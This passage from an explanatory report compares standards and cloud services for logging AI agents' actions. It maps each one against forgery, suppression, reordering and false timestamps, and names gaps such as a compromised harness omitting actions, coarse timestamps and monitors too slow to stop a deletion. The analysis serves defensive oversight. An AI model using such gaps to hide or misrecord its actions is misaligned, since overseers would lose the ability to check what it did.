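Two draft standards could add the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. According to ISO, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, and organisations should use it with a risk management system. Zhao reports that the standard had been at stage 50.20, the start of ISO's final vote, since 28 August 2026.

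CEN-CENELEC sent the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to its members for comment in May 2026. It describes the draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on logging, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft was still awaiting approval in late September, according to Zhao.

The public summaries of the two drafts don't mention tamper evidence, completeness or clock accuracy, though the full texts may cover them. The European draft could matter more to providers because, if the Commission lists the final standard in the Official Journal as supporting the AI Act, authorities will presume that providers who follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standard would remain voluntary, but if it required tamper-evident logs, providers would have a strong reason to add them.

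### Internet-Drafts and OWASP's list

The IETF's *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), a working-group draft from September 2026, is more specific about agents. It builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which a server issues permissions as grants. Zhao quotes the AIMS rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The draft also states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation by itself and must be tied to a grant from the server.

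The AIMS draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A record with only these fields could show that the agent asked to delete something without identifying exactly what. Zhao suggests adding the arguments and binding each approval to them. The AIMS draft also leaves each organisation to write its own policy and decide how to judge compliance.

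A "MUST" in an Internet-Draft applies only to people who choose to implement that draft. It creates no legal duty, and the IETF may change or abandon the text. A customer could make the requirement binding by writing it into a contract, preferably one that names the exact version of the draft.

Another Internet-Draft defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit records. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise it for lacking Merkle batches, blockchain anchoring, selective disclosure and an evaluation. A company could add most of these separately, and could anchor the chain with a transparency service of the kind described earlier.

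The security organisation OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* in December 2025. The list covers risks such as tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. None of its ten headings is about attacks on the log itself, but in the entry on tool misuse, ASI02, OWASP recommends logging the arguments that AIMS leaves out. The list is guidance and is not legally binding.

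### NIST's audit controls

NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls discussed earlier, binds US federal agencies, while most other organisations can choose whether to use it. Besides AU-5, on logging failures, these controls address the four attacks:

| Control | Main requirement | Attack it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-8, time stamps | Use the system's clock, at a chosen level of detail, and relate the time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) | False time | The clock is precise but wrong |
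| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Changing, deleting or reordering stored records | An authorised administrator rewrites them |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, took chosen actions | Forgery | A thief uses the genuine key |
| AU-12, audit record generation | Generate records of chosen events on chosen components | Suppression at the source | A compromised harness omits an action |

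AU-8, AU-9 and AU-12 are in all three baselines, but AU-10 is only in the strictest. Only the strictest baseline includes two useful additions to AU-9, which require cryptographic protection and storage on a separate system. It is also the only one with an addition to AU-12 that requires a combined log in which timestamps agree within a tolerance the organisation chooses. Of these controls, this is the closest to a defence against reordering. A company could comply with a tolerance of ten seconds, but then nobody could tell from its log whether the grant in the example came before the deletion, because the two were only six seconds apart.

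Synchronising clocks is a separate control, SC-45, which isn't in any of the three baselines. An organisation could therefore meet the strictest baseline with an approval clock that is 30 seconds slow, unless the tolerance it chose ruled that out.

NIST has started to adapt its SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that tailor the catalogue to particular kinds of system, including separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay could, for example, set a maximum clock error for approval records or require a second writer. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI documentation is less relevant, because it covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that approval gates therefore have no defined place in the draft. Zhao also asks standards bodies to require each deployment to name a second writer for every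 class of consequential action and to compare the two writers' accounts routinely.

### AWS CloudTrail

Cloud services already provide some of these protections. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records requests to Amazon's cloud, including who made them, when and from which address. Amazon writes the records, so a compromised harness can't alter them or leave its own requests out.

Customers can have CloudTrail deliver log files to their own storage and produce a signed digest file every hour. It protects the files as follows:

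1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it lists the new files and their hashes in a digest.
3. It adds the hash and signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain.
4. It signs the new digest with Amazon's private key.

An auditor can use Amazon's public key to detect whether anyone has changed, deleted or added a CloudTrail log file since delivery. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the links between their own batches to CloudTrail's chain of digests. CloudTrail produces a digest every hour, even if nothing happened. If an intruder stops the logging, the digests stop too, but the auditor has to watch for the gap.

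The digests don't show that CloudTrail recorded everything that matters. CloudTrail would record the deletion if the agent made it through a request to DynamoDB, one of Amazon's own databases. It wouldn't record the SQL command `DROP TABLE` sent to a database that Amazon hosts, because that command goes directly to the database, so the company would need the database's own log. CloudTrail also leaves out many requests to read or change individual items of data unless the customer turns on logging for them.

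Entries in CloudTrail's files don't appear in any particular order. Their timestamps come from the Amazon machine that handled each request and are rounded to the second, so they don't show which of two requests in the same second came first. An auditor has to trust Amazon to record requests correctly, keep its clocks accurate and protect its signing key. The digest chain wouldn't stop Amazon from signing two different histories, although Amazon has much less reason to do so than the company under investigation.

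Amazon automatically keeps a searchable history of the last 90 days of administrative requests, and customers can't edit it. Long-term log files are optional. Digests, which let customers detect changed or deleted log files, are on by default when a customer sets up the logs through Amazon's website but off by default through the programming interface. A company that creates its logs with a script should check this setting.

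### Microsoft's audit log for Copilot

Microsoft records the use of its Copilot assistants in the audit log of Purview, its compliance service. A record lists the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot used, but doesn't contain the text of the prompt or the answer. Auditing is on by default for most business customers, but an administrator with the right permissions can turn it off.

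The log is useful as a second record because Microsoft produces it, not the customer. But unlike CloudTrail, it has no signed digests that a customer can check, so auditors have to trust Microsoft that the records are complete and that their contents, order and times are correct. Even an honest provider can make mistakes, as with the missing file names that Microsoft fixed in August 2025. A customer that exports records also has to protect the copy, for example by getting a trusted timestamp for its hash.

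Microsoft keeps Copilot records for 180 days by default. The AI Act's minimum is six months, which is at least 181 days, so a company using Copilot for a high-risk purpose couldn't rely on the default setting to meet it. Amazon's 90-day history would also be too short.

Neither service delivers records fast enough for a monitor to stop the deletion in the example, where the command comes 25 seconds after the request. CloudTrail typically delivers records after about five minutes, and Microsoft's can take an hour or more to appear.

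### Coverage of the four attacks

| Rule or service | Forgery | Suppression | Reordering | False time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Nothing specific | The system must be able to record relevant events | Nothing specific | Times of use for remote biometric systems, with no limit on error |
| EU rules for cloud and similar providers | Protection from unauthorised changes | Backups, redundant logging and independent monitoring | Synchronised clocks where feasible | Synchronised clocks where feasible |
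| EU rules for financial firms | Protection against tampering | Protection against deletion, and detection of logging failures | Synchronised clocks | A documented, reliable time source |
| SP 800-53, strictest baseline | Cryptographic protection and non-repudiation | Separate storage, and alerts when logging fails | A combined log with a chosen time tolerance | Timestamps, but no required outside time source |
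| AIMS draft | Tamper-evident records | Minimum fields, but no required second writer | Tamper-evident records, if the protection covers their order | Tamper evidence doesn't correct a wrong clock |
| CloudTrail with digests | Detects changed or added files | Detects deleted files, but not requests it never recorded | Detects changes after delivery, but entries have no set order | Relies on Amazon's clocks |
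| Microsoft's Copilot log | Relies on Microsoft | Relies on Microsoft | Relies on Microsoft | Relies on Microsoft's clocks |
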